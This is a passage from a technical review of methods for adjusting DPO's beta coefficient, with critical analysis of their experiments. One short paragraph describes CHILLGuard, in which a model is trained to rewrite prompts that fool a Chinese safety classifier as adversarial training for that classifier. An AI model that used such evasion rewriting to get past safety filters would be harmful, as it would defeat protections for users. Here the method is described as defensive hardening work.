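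None of these three methods limits the KL of the whole policy. Adding a hyper response doesn't limit it because, when each labeled response has a probability of around e^−120, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one under both models, however much the policy shifts probability among the responses inside it. Keeping the labeled responses' probabilities stable can still help, because a model that keeps them likely will probably keep similar text likely too. But that depends on how the model generalizes, so developers need to measure the KL.

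## Adjusting beta batch by batch

A fixed beta treats every preference pair alike, although some pairs contain two nearly equal responses and others have an obvious winner. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposed setting a new beta for each batch, based on how clearly the policy already separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Later rules adjust beta using other signals, including a running estimate of the KL divergence.

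### Close pairs and widely separated pairs

Wu and colleagues began with an experiment on two versions of the HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 170,000 dialogues. The "low gap" version was the original dataset. For the "high gap" version, they kept the preferred responses but replaced each rejected response with one generated by an SFT version of Pythia 2.8B. They trained Pythia models of three sizes for one epoch and used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses.

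With low-gap pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4B model's win rate from about 42% to 33%. With high-gap pairs, a higher beta tended to help. Wu and colleagues conclude that low-gap pairs are informative and should get a small beta, whereas a small beta on high-gap pairs leads to overfitting.

The two datasets differ in more than the gap, though. In the high-gap version, the rejected responses come from a model similar to the one being trained, so DPO makes the policy's typical text less likely. That alone could favor a larger beta.

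### The rule and the filter

β-DPO measures each pair by its reward discrepancy, M, which is the margin Delta multiplied by a baseline beta0, usually 0.1. The beta for a batch is

`beta = beta0 × [1 + alpha × (batch mean of M − M0)]`

M0 is a running mean of M. After each batch, the algorithm keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new batch's mean, so M0 mostly reflects the last ten or so batches. Alpha sets how strongly beta responds. Wu and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 2 and usually got the best results between 0.6 and 1.

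Suppose alpha is 0.6 and M0 is 1, which corresponds to an average margin of 10. The table shows a typical pair from a batch above the running mean and one from a batch below it.

| | Batch above the mean | Batch below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 15 | 5 |
| M | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Beta | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Gradient at a fixed beta of 0.1 | −0.0182 | −0.0378 |
| Gradient at the adjusted beta | −0.0162 | −0.0289 |

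The adjustment weakens the gradient by 23% in the batch below the mean and by 11% in the other, although Wu and colleagues intend the smaller beta to allow more assertive updates on close pairs. Lowering beta strengthens a pair's gradient only when beta × Delta is above about 1.28. Below that, the decrease in beta, which multiplies the sigmoid, outweighs the increase in the sigmoid.

A small beta normally lets a pair keep moving the policy for longer, but in a single epoch each pair contributes to only one update, so the batch's beta works mainly as a weight on that update. Adam would cancel a constant beta, but it doesn't cancel this weight, because the weight changes from batch to batch.

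Beta also changes little when batches are random samples. If M has a standard deviation of 2 across pairs, the mean of 64 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.25, and beta typically changes by about 15%. By comparison, the sweeps in earlier sections varied beta by factors of ten or more.

The second part of β-DPO is a filter. The algorithm weights each pair by a normal curve centered on M0, with a running estimate of the standard deviation, and then draws 80% of the batch at random according to these weights. A pair two standard deviations from the center has about 14% of the weight of one at the center, and a pair three away has about 1%. The filter tends to remove pairs that the policy already separates easily and pairs that it ranks strongly the wrong way, the latter of which Wu and colleagues suspect are mislabeled. In their conference slides, they say that the filter is not a new method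 but makes training more stable.

### How much of the gain comes from the filter

Wu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the original HH-RLHF data. These are the win rates for the smallest and largest models:

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.19 | 51.51 |
| Dynamic beta only | 27.15 | 55.19 |
| Filter only | 29.03 | 53.42 |
| Both | 30.18 | 57.07 |

For the 2.8B model, the full method gained 5.56 points. The filter contributed 1.91 points on its own and 1.88 when added to the dynamic beta, so it accounts for about a third of the gain. For the 410M model, it accounts for 71% to 76% of the gain. The 1.4B model improved from 42.78 to 43.51 with the dynamic beta alone and to 48.67 with both parts, so adding the filter accounts for 88% of the total gain.

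The paper describes these gains as exceeding 10%, a relative figure, and gives no error bars. If the test used 256 prompts, as the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues did, each win rate would have a standard error of about 3 points. The exact win rates are therefore uncertain, but the full method did best at all three sizes.

The best filters were stricter than the default, removing 30% of each batch for the 2.8B model and half for the 410M model. In another test by Wu and colleagues, removing the 20% of each batch with the largest gradients worked better than removing the 20% with the smallest gradients or 10% from each end. The DPO gradient is largest for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way, so much of the benefit may come from skipping mislabeled pairs.

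On summarization, where the filter helped most, β-DPO was the only method to win more than half of its comparisons at every sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). At a temperature of 1, its win rate was 54%, compared with 25% for DPO.

### One beta per batch or one per pair

The same rule can give each pair its own beta by replacing the batch mean with the pair's own M. To compare the two versions, Wu and colleagues mixed high-gap and low-gap pairs in different proportions:

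| Share of high-gap pairs | DPO | Beta set by batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.17 | 57.68 |
| 20% | 50.56 | 56.15 |
| 30% | 47.95 | 51.25 |
| 40% | 29.15 | 34.92 |

Setting beta by pair gave a win rate of 49.18 at a 10% share, slightly below DPO, and only 16.82 at a 40% share.

One danger of the per-pair rule is that beta can become negative. This happens whenever

`M < M0 − 1/alpha`

With alpha at 0.6 and M0 at 1, beta turns negative when M falls below −0.67, which corresponds to a margin of about −6.7. A pair with a margin of −20 has an M of −2, and its beta is 0.1 × (1 − 1.8) = −0.08. Beta times the margin is then +1.6, so the pair gets the same loss as a correctly ordered one. The gradient also changes sign, so training lowers the margin further and makes beta more negative. A pair with a margin of 50 gets a beta of 0.34, and its gradient weight falls to about 4 in 100 million.

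The paper's equations and algorithm listing set no lower limit on beta, but one of its tests suggests that the code does. Wu and colleagues replaced the running mean with a constant M0 and tried values from 0 to 10. Every M is zero when training starts, so with an M0 of 10 and an alpha of 0.6, beta would start at −0.5 and the model would learn to prefer the rejected responses. But that run's win rate was 56.75, almost as high as the 57.07 with the running mean. Either the code keeps beta positive or alpha was below 0.1 in this test.

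If the code does impose a floor, beta in the run with M0 at 10 would have stayed at that floor until the average M came close to 10. A small, nearly constant beta combined with the filter would then have done about as well as the dynamic rule. Small betas also worked better on this dataset in the motivating experiment. Comparing β-DPO with filtered DPO at several fixed betas below 0.1 would show whether the dynamic rule itself helps, but the filter-only baseline used 0.1.

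Wu and colleagues attribute the failure of the per-pair rule to outliers, and they found that the rule widened the spread of M during training. A feedback loop between M and beta would widen the spread, but it can't be the whole explanation for the failure, because per-pair adjustment also lowered scores on SimPO when M came from a separate reward model, which training does not change. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.70 to 49.05 with one reward model and from 44.70 to 43.84 with another. Batch-level adjustment raised the original scores to 54.86 and 45.65.

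A batch-level rule avoids extreme betas, but it can't give low-gap pairs a small beta and high-gap pairs a large one, which seems desirable given the motivating experiment. All pairs in a batch get the same beta, and that beta changes little between batches because most random batches have a similar mix of pairs. When 40% of the data is high-gap, about two-thirds of random batches of 64 contain between 34% and 46% high-gap pairs. Using nearly the same beta for all pairs may be why the win rate with batch-level adjustment still fell by 16 points between the 30% and 40% mixtures.

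### Results on newer models

Wu and colleagues also applied β-DPO to instruction-tuned models and reported higher length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores than DPO: 43.38 against 40.44 for Llama 3 8B, and 23.56 against 20.98 for Mistral 7B. An independent rerun did not reproduce the advantage. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, fine-tuned two base models on a chat dataset and then trained them on UltraFeedback:

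| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| β-DPO | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7 | 22.1 |

In both studies, the differences between DPO and β-DPO are small enough to be noise. Qu and colleagues were also promoting their own method, so they had less reason to tune β-DPO carefully. Still, the results together give little reason to expect a reliable gain from β-DPO on current models.

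LSC-DPO moves beta in the opposite direction. To keep the gradient from fading, it lowers beta when the batch's average beta × Delta rises above a target. If the controller holds beta × Delta at 0.5, for example, beta is 0.05 when the average margin is 10 and 0.01 when it is 50. This removes most of the restraint that a fixed beta places on the policy as margins grow. Changing beta on a preset schedule had little effect. Llama 3 scored between 19.1 and 20.3 with linear, exponential and cosine schedules.

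### Steering beta by a running KL estimate

Both β-DPO and LSC-DPO respond to margins on the training pairs, which don't determine the KL divergence. A more direct approach is to measure the KL during training and adjust beta to keep the KL near a target.

This kind of feedback control is common in reinforcement learning, where the loss contains an explicit KL penalty. A controller raises the penalty's coefficient when the measured KL is above the target and lowers it when the KL is below. *Pixelis* (2026) describes a controller that targets 0.15 nats per token and tries to keep the KL between 0.10 and 0.20. It adjusts the coefficient using the current error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error. Its settings are meant to bring the KL close to the target in under 200 steps.

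Adjusting beta by feedback gives less control over the policy in DPO than in reinforcement learning, where a higher coefficient pulls the policy back towards the reference model. In DPO, the gradient on a pair raises the margin, Delta, at any positive beta, so a higher beta can weaken this push but can't reverse it. While beta × Delta is below about 1.28, a higher beta strengthens the push. A pull back towards the reference can come only from other pairs, for instance when annotators disagree.

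Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, nevertheless built such a controller, called DualLoop-DPO. It has two feedback loops. The fast loop raises beta on batches where the model is uncertain, as measured by entropy H (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options):

`beta = base × (1 + 4H)`

The slow loop changes the base after each step, using a running average of the KL and a target of 0.04:

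`new base = base × exp(0.01 × (average KL − 0.04) / 0.04)`

The base starts at 0.1 and must stay between 0.05 and 2. The slow loop does nothing while the average KL is within 10% of the target.

The slow loop changes the base very slowly for an experiment of 120 steps. If the KL stayed at twice its target throughout, the base would rise by 1% per step and end at 0.33. If the KL stayed 20% above target, the base would reach only 0.127. The fast loop can multiply beta by five within one step if H is scaled from 0 to 1.

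Chai's explanation of the controller is inconsistent. He writes that a high beta amplifies updates and causes drift from the reference model, but the slow loop raises beta when the policy has drifted too far, which would make the drift worse if he were right. The equation agrees with the derivation of DPO, while the fast loop relies on beta's effect on update size to strengthen learning from uncertain batches.

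In a very small experiment, Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 pairs from UltraFeedback, in batches of four, with a single seed. He used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original weights in 4 bits to save memory. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged responses to 200 prompts. Averaged over both judges, DualLoop-DPO won 87.0% of comparisons against the untrained model, 86.3% against DPO with a fixed beta and 86.0% against DPO with a decreasing beta schedule.

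These win rates are hard to reconcile with Chai's earlier test on 50 prompts, which he used to choose the fixed beta. In that test, DPO at a beta of 0.2 beat the untrained model in 92% of comparisons according to GPT-4o-mini and 84% according to Gemini, for an average of 88%. If DualLoop-DPO and fixed-beta DPO beat the same opponent about equally often, each should win about half of their direct comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The small number of prompts can't plausibly explain a gap between 50% and 86%.

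Win rates also depended on the judge in comparisons with other adaptive methods. DualLoop-DPO won 91.3% of comparisons against β-DPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but 63.8% with Gemini. The figures were almost the same against ε-DPO, a per-pair method that had outperformed β-DPO in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

On prompts from HH-RLHF, where the judges chose the safer response, DualLoop-DPO beat fixed-beta DPO 83.3% of the time but beat the untrained model only 30.5%. All the DPO variants did worse than the untrained model on this test. Chai acknowledges this failure, and also that the study included no human evaluation or larger-scale tests.

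Removing the fast loop lowered the win rate from 86% to 80%, and removing the smoothing of the KL estimate lowered it to 78%. Chai does not report a run without the slow loop, so the contribution of KL feedback is unknown. A valid KL estimate requires fresh samples, and he does not say whether he used them. He also does not report the KL of any trained model, so there is no evidence that the controller kept the divergence near 0.04.

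## Setting a separate beta for each preference pair

The per-pair version of β-DPO scored below ordinary DPO, so Wu and colleagues adjusted beta by batch instead. In 2025, Lee, Han and colleagues returned to setting beta for each pair with ε-DPO, proposed in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. For each pair, ε-DPO estimates what the policy gap would be if beta were slightly lower or slightly higher. It then moves that pair's beta towards the value that gives the larger gap.

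### Estimating the policy at another beta

Training a model at every candidate beta would be far too slow, so ε-DPO uses an approximation that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. Their aim was to change the beta of a finished model without retraining it. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the ratio of policy to reference probability is proportional to exp(reward/beta). Dividing beta by a number lambda therefore raises that ratio to the power lambda:

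`policy at beta/lambda ∝ reference × (policy at beta / reference)^lambda`

A lambda of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained policy, and 2 gives the policy that is optimal at half the beta. Normalizing this formula requires a sum over every possible response, so Liu, Guo and colleagues apply it one token at a time. That amounts to mixing the two models' logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into token probabilities:

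`next-token probabilities = softmax(lambda × policy logits + (1 − lambda) × reference logits)`

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the reference model gives one of them a probability of 50% while the policy gives it 80%. Halving beta raises the policy's probability for that token to 94%, and doubling beta lowers it to 67%.

To test the approximation, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a summarization model with reinforcement learning at a beta of 0.1. They compared its mixtures with models retrained at betas from 0.2 down to 0.01, using Google's PaLM 2 as the judge on 1,000 posts. The win rates generally agreed, and both approaches pointed to a beta below 0.1.

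The evidence for DPO is less encouraging. Since Zephyr's beta was 0.1, a lambda of 10 should approximate a beta of 0.01. In the example Liu, Guo and colleagues show, the reply at that setting is partly garbled, but retraining Zephyr's SFT model at 0.01 gave the best Mistral score in the 2024 sweep. This is only one reply, but it suggests that a mixture so far from the trained policy is a poor guide to what DPO would produce. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which extends the method to image generators, also reports worse images when lambda is above 1.

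Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, also used mixed logits in training, to realign a small reasoning model. The realigned model used 55% fewer tokens with no loss in performance.

### How ε-DPO moves beta

ε-DPO stays very close to the trained policy. It takes a small number ε, usually 0.01, and considers two neighboring betas:

| | Beta | Logits |
|---|---|---|
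| Lower | beta / (1 + ε) | (1 + ε) × policy − ε × reference |
| Higher | beta / (1 − ε) | (1 − ε) × policy + ε × reference |

For each pair, the algorithm computes the policy gap under both mixtures and under the current policy. If the gap shrinks steadily from the lower beta to the higher one, the pair gets the lower beta. If it grows steadily, the pair gets the higher beta. Otherwise the pair keeps the current value. The policy then takes an ordinary DPO step with these betas, and their average becomes the shared beta for the next batch:

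`new shared beta = mean of the pair betas in the batch`

This requires no extra passes through either model, because DPO already computes both sets of logits. However, computing the reference model's contribution before training becomes much harder, because ε-DPO needs a stored score for every vocabulary entry at every token, whereas ordinary DPO needs only one stored number per response. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that is about 38 million scores for a 300-token response.

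The approximation also assumes that the current policy is optimal for the current beta, which is least true early in training. Lee and colleagues suspect this is why larger values of ε gave lower scores at the start of a run.

### What the test measures

For responses of a single token, the test reduces to the sign of the margin. Both responses follow the same prompt, so the softmax's normalizing constant cancels, and the estimated policy gap is

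`gap(lambda) = lambda × policy gap + (1 − lambda) × reference gap = reference gap + lambda × Delta`

Lowering beta raises lambda, which widens the gap exactly when Delta is positive. ε-DPO therefore lowers beta when the policy gap exceeds the reference gap and raises it when the policy gap is smaller. If the policy gap is 1 and the reference gap is −4, Delta is 5, and the estimated gap is 1.05 at the lower beta and 0.95 at the higher one. At the start of training, Delta is zero and beta does not change.

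The exact formula for whole responses would give the same rule at any length, because its normalizing constant depends only on the prompt. Longer responses depart from it because the approximation normalizes at each token. After the first token, the two responses have different preceding text, so their constants no longer cancel. For a small ε, the estimated gap widens as beta falls only if

`Delta > K(preferred) − K(rejected)`

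K is the reverse KL between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, summed over the positions in a response. Suppose the KL is 0.5 nats at every position, the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 20. The threshold is then 50 − 10 = 40, so a pair with a margin of 30 gets a higher beta even though the policy already favors the preferred response more than the reference does. The test therefore tends to raise beta when the preferred response is longer, regardless of how hard the pair is.

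Lee and colleagues give examples in their appendix that fit this account. They applied the test to a policy trained on HH-RLHF with DPO at a beta of 0.1. The test raised beta for one pair despite its implicit reward margin of +30.4; the preferred response in that pair was three times as long as the rejected one. It lowered beta for another pair with a margin of −12.0. These were the most extreme exceptions, so for pairs with margins above +30.4 or below −12.0, the sign of the margin still determined whether beta rose or fell.

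With ε at 0.01, every pair's beta is within about 1% of the shared value, but the shared value itself can move much further because its changes accumulate. If three-quarters of pairs lowered beta and one-quarter raised it at every step, the shared beta would fall by about 0.5% per update. Over the roughly 470 updates in one pass through UltraFeedback, it would drop from 0.01 to 0.001. Lee and colleagues attribute their gains to controlling beta for each pair, but much of the effect may come from this gradual decline. A run that updated the shared beta in the same way but gave every pair in a batch the same value would help distinguish between the two explanations.

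### Results on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF

Lee and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models for one epoch on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, starting from a beta of 0.01. They compared ε-DPO with β-DPO and with TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. The results for Llama 3 8B include Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult technical questions:

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
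|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| TR-DPO, periodic replacement | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, gradual blending | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

For Mistral 7B, ε-DPO had a length-controlled score of 35.6, compared with 26.8 for DPO. On Arena-Hard, ε-DPO scored 17.2, only slightly above DPO's 16.3 and below SimPO's 21.0.

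The baselines are a weakness of this comparison. Lee and colleagues searched 12 combinations of learning rate and ε for their own method but copied the other scores from earlier papers. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, later tuned ordinary DPO on the same Llama model in a similar setup, trying 16 combinations of learning rate and beta. Their best run scored 46.4, the same as ε-DPO. The untrained model scored 2.5 points higher in their evaluation than in Lee and colleagues', so it is fairer to compare gains over the untrained model. Tuned DPO gained 17.9 points, ε-DPO 20.4 and the copied DPO baseline 14.3. Tuning alone would therefore account for more than half of ε-DPO's apparent advantage.

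Lee and colleagues ran their own baselines on HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the preferred responses, then trained it with DPO, ε-DPO and both forms of TR-DPO at betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. PairRM, a model that ranks responses, compared each policy's output with the dataset's preferred responses. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. Both forms of TR-DPO moved further from the reference and had lower win rates than ε-DPO at the same KL.

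This comparison is more informative than the UltraFeedback table because a method can't look better just by letting the policy drift further. But it covers only one small model and leaves out β-DPO, so there is no evidence on which of the two adaptive rules uses KL more efficiently.

### Rules that move beta in opposite directions

β-DPO raises beta as margins grow, whereas ε-DPO mostly lowers it. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference on policies trained with DPO: the pairs whose beta their test would raise had smaller margins on average. They argue that β-DPO's per-pair version failed because it gives confusing pairs too little weight and treats a large margin as a sign of a clear quality gap.

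Two of their examples illustrate the second problem. In one, a user asked about a singer's background, and the policy strongly favored a response that gave only links over one that told her life story. That pair looks mislabeled, but β-DPO would treat it as easy. In the other, the rejected response recommended a baking guide without supplying it. The quality gap was obvious, yet the margin was −43.2. Lee and colleagues picked these pairs for their extreme margins, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

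The disagreement has continued in newer methods:

| Method | What beta responds to | Beta as the margin grows | Pairs that share a beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Average margin, against a running mean | Rises | Whole batch |
| CHILLGuard's rule | Average margin, against a running mean | Rises | Whole batch |
| DynamicPO | Policy gaps, with no reference term | Rises | None |
| DualLoop-DPO, fast loop | Model's uncertainty | Falls, if a larger margin means less uncertainty | Whole batch |
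| LSC-DPO | Average beta × Delta, against a target | Falls | Whole batch |
| ε-DPO | Change in the estimated policy gap | Mostly falls | None, but values stay within about 1% |

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, used their rule while building a safety classifier for Chinese text. They trained a separate model to rewrite prompts in ways that fool the classifier, then fine-tuned the classifier on the results. Only the rewriting model used DPO, with

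`beta = base × sigmoid(batch mean of the scaled margin) / sigmoid(running mean)`

The scaled margin is the base beta times Delta. If the running mean is 1, a batch mean of 1.5 raises beta by 12% and a batch mean of 0.5 lowers it by 15%. The sigmoids keep beta positive, which avoids the reversed gradients that β-DPO's formula allows. Yu and colleagues describe the rule as adjusting beta for each example, but their equations average over the batch after removing outliers, so the rule is a batch-level method.

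Replacing standard DPO with this rule raised the overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 88.45 to 89.43 for the 4B classifier and from 88.85 to 89.77 for the 8B one. The 1.7B classifier improved from 72.57 to 82.72, but it had scored 77.43 after an earlier round that used no DPO, so much of its gain may reflect an unusually poor run with standard DPO.

DynamicPO does set beta separately for each comparison. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, trained language models to predict which item a user will choose next. Each example has one chosen item and 15 others, called negatives. DynamicPO keeps the negatives that are hardest to tell from the chosen item and gives each its own beta:

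`beta = base × [1 + 0.5 × tanh((p − e − 6) / (|p| + |e|))]`

Here p is the log-probability of the chosen item minus that of the hard negative, and e is the log-probability of the hard negative minus the average log-probability of the easy negatives. If the base is 1 and e is 5, beta is 0.57 when p is 2 and 1.17 when p is 20.

Most of DynamicPO's gain comes from selecting negatives. On the LastFM music dataset, the model picked the right item 58.5% of the time without DynamicPO, 65.9% with selection alone, and 66.6% with the changing beta as well. LastFM has 1,220 sequences, and one-tenth of them form the test set, so the 0.7-point gain from the changing beta amounts to less than one test sequence. On the two larger datasets, the changing beta added 0.5 and 0.8 points.

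Hu and colleagues also report that adding β-DPO's calibration to their selection method lowered performance by 0.32%. A drop that small is weak evidence of harm, but it does suggest that β-DPO's gains don't carry over automatically. They suggest that the right direction and size of the adjustment may depend on the task.

### Why opposite rules can all report gains

Part of the explanation is beta's effect on update size, which Kruzhilov measured. Lowering beta can shrink or enlarge a pair's gradient, depending on where beta starts. For a pair with a margin of 5 in an ordinary DPO loss, lowering beta by 43% shrinks the gradient from 0.038 to 0.025 if beta starts at 0.1, but increases it from 0.007 to 0.031 if beta starts at 1. β-DPO usually starts from 0.1 and DynamicPO from 1, so they can have opposite effects on training even though both lower beta on hard pairs.

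The published experiments also differ in more than the direction in which they adjust beta. β-DPO includes a filter, DynamicPO selects negatives, and ε-DPO lets the shared beta drift during training. Any of these could improve a model even if the per-pair or per-batch adjustment did nothing. A poorly tuned baseline can also make almost any adjustment look helpful.

The size of the adjustments also matters. Beta differs by about 2% at most between pairs in an ε-DPO batch, whereas β-DPO's unsuccessful per-pair rule could make it negative. ε-DPO may have avoided that failure simply by making much smaller changes. A direct test would compare one rule with the same rule with its adjustments reversed, using the same average beta, data and filter, and measure win rates at equal KL. Without such a test, there is little basis for preferring either direction.

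### What a per-pair beta does to the theory

When each pair has its own beta, the policy no longer defines a single reward for each response. The implicit reward is beta times the log ratio, so a response with a log ratio of 20 has an implicit reward of 2 in a pair with a beta of 0.1 and 4 in a pair with a beta of 0.2.

This can make perfectly consistent preferences impossible to fit. Suppose responses A, B and C to the same prompt have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0:

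| Pair | Reward difference | Margin needed at beta 0.1 | Pair's own beta | Margin needed at that beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| B over C | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| A over C | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 20 |

Margins are differences of log ratios, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. With a single beta, 10 + 10 = 20 and one policy fits all three pairs. With separate betas, the first two target margins sum to 15 but the target for A over C is 20, so no policy fits all three. Training produces a compromise, which is generally not the solution of the KL-penalized objective for the true rewards at any single beta.

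A fixed beta for each pair could still make sense if it reflected how reliable the annotators' judgment was. The beta in the loss is the KL coefficient divided by the noise scale, so a more reliable judgment could have a higher beta with the same KL coefficient. This interpretation requires information about each judgment's reliability, but ε-DPO and DynamicPO compute beta from the policy's own probabilities, which change during training.

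Letting beta vary by prompt causes no such conflict, because all pairs for a prompt share one beta. The constant Z(x) still cancels, and each prompt has its own well-defined KL problem. A developer could therefore hold the policy closer to the reference on some prompts than on others. When a dataset has only one pair per prompt, a fixed per-pair beta is also a prompt-level beta. In ε-DPO, beta differs so little between pairs that the conflict hardly matters in practice. The larger problem is that the shared beta drifts, so its starting value is a poor guide to the final nominal regularization.

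AdaDPO departs from the derivation by using different coefficients for the two responses within a pair. It multiplies the preferred response's log ratio by a larger coefficient as the policy learns to favor that response, up to twice beta, and keeps beta for the rejected response. Chen and colleagues designed it to balance the gradients on the two responses' probabilities, not to control KL. Because the coefficients differ, Z(x) no longer cancels, and the loss changes when both log-probabilities shift by the same amount. With coefficients of 0.11 and 0.1, subtracting 100 from both log-probabilities lowers the scaled margin by 1, whereas the margin in ordinary DPO would stay the same.

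AdaDPO is therefore closer to the methods that stop both responses from losing probability than to the other rules for setting beta. Its best length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 48.3, compared with 46.4 for tuned DPO. Each score has a standard error of 1.8, but AdaDPO did better in 13 of the 16 settings. On Arena-Hard it scored slightly lower than DPO, 41.5 against 42.9.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, avoid the conflict by treating beta as a random variable. Their loss averages the predicted probability over a distribution of betas:

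`loss = −log(average over beta of sigmoid(beta × Delta))`

The idea comes from economics, where mixed logit models describe people who differ in how sharply they distinguish between options. All pairs share the same distribution over beta, so no pair has its own beta. Training can learn this distribution along with the policy. The loss is compatible with a single reward function and a single KL coefficient, if annotators vary in how decisive their judgments are.

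Averaging over beta changes how the loss treats extreme pairs. In one version, beta starts with a gamma distribution whose mean is about 0.12. A pair with a margin of −100 then has a gradient of about 0.017, compared with 0.1 at a fixed beta of 0.1, so a mislabeled pair does less damage. At a margin of +100, the gradient is about 0.0003 instead of 0.000005. MixDPO therefore pushes harder on pairs the policy already separates widely, which could increase the KL.

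Imai and colleagues report that MixDPO improved on DPO by 11.2 points with Pythia 2.8B, using 425 test examples per dataset. The gains were largest on datasets with more varied preferences, as the model of varying annotators predicts. But they ran DPO only at a beta of 0.1 while trying several distributions and learning rates for MixDPO, so part of the gain may again come from tuning.

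## Using a stronger model as the reference

Most of the experiments so far used a copy of the starting policy as the reference. In the rest of their 2024 study, Liu and colleagues tried training without a reference model, then with a reference model stronger than the SFT model.

### Training without a reference

Removing the reference gap from the DPO loss leaves

`loss = −log sigmoid(beta × policy gap)`

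Liu and colleagues show that this loss also follows from a reward objective:

`maximize: expected reward + beta × entropy of the policy`

Entropy here is the average negative log-probability over the policy's own samples. The best policy is exp(r/beta)/Z(x). Solving for the reward, as in DPO, gives beta times the policy's log-probability plus a Z(x) term that cancels within a pair.

The objective still has an implicit reference, the uniform distribution. With N possible responses, the policy's KL divergence from that distribution is log N minus the policy's entropy, so rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing divergence from a model that gives every response the same probability. In theory, a larger beta therefore pulls the policy towards random text.

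A further variant rewards a response by how well it predicts the prompt. By Bayes' theorem, this is equivalent to DPO with a reference that never sees the prompt, and the SFT model played that role. These are the best results for Mistral 7B with each loss:

| | AlpacaEval 2 score | Pairs the policy ranks correctly | Average length | Best beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
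| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| No reference | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| Reference without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

DPO's lead is only about two standard errors over the reference-free loss and one and a half over the other variant, so output length is part of the evidence for using a reference. The model trained without a reference wrote responses twice as long as those of the DPO model. A likely reason is that long responses have low summed log-probabilities. DPO measures each response's log-probability relative to the reference model's, whereas the reference-free loss requires a long preferred response to become more likely than a short rejected one. The end-of-sequence probabilities of the model trained without a reference also differed less between preferred and rejected responses.

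### Two stronger references

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the same two starting policies but took the reference log-probabilities from either Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 (which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2) or Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.40).

| Policy | Reference | Beta 0.005 | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 1 | Beta 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral-Instruct | 15.34 | 17.18 | 19.58 | 20.25 | 18.74 |
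| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 | 11.70 | 15.37 | 10.99 | 9.59 | 13.29 |
| Tulu 2 | Mistral-Instruct | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate | 7.85 | 7.61 |
| Tulu 2 | Llama 3 | 3.29 | 9.16 | 10.31 | 11.17 | 9.79 |

With their own SFT models as references, Mistral's best score was 16.25 and Tulu 2's was 10.46. Using Mistral-Instruct as the reference raised Mistral's best score by 4 points, about two standard errors, but left Tulu 2 slightly below its SFT score of 8.50. Llama 3, by far the strongest model here, didn't help Mistral and raised Tulu 2's best score by 0.7 points, well within the noise. In the two pairings that improved on the policy's own SFT reference, the best beta was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for that reference.

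### What changes when the policy and reference start apart

When the reference is a copy of the policy, every margin starts at zero. With a different reference, the margin can start far from zero, because it equals the SFT model's gap minus the reference's gap. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports average gaps on a version of UltraFeedback of −38.6 nats for an SFT model and −25.1 for the same model after DPO on other data. Training the SFT model with the DPO-trained one as the reference would therefore start at an average margin of −13.5. At beta 0.1, a pair with that margin has a loss of 1.58 instead of the usual 0.69. *sDPO* also reports a much higher initial loss in such a run.

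Beta then determines how differently the loss treats pairs on either side of zero. The table gives the sigmoid weight in the gradient at the first step:

| Starting margin | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| −5 | 51% | 62% | 99% |
| +5 | 49% | 38% | 0.7% |
| +20 | 45% | 12% | almost 0% |

Dividing the loss by beta, as in Kruzhilov's centered-softplus loss, shows where this leads.

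`loss / beta = (1/beta) × log(1 + e^(−beta × Delta))`

If Delta is positive, the exponential vanishes as beta grows, and so does the whole expression. If Delta is negative, the exponential dominates the 1, the logarithm approaches −beta × Delta, and the expression approaches −Delta. In the limit,

`loss / beta → max(0, −Delta) = max(0, reference gap − policy gap)`

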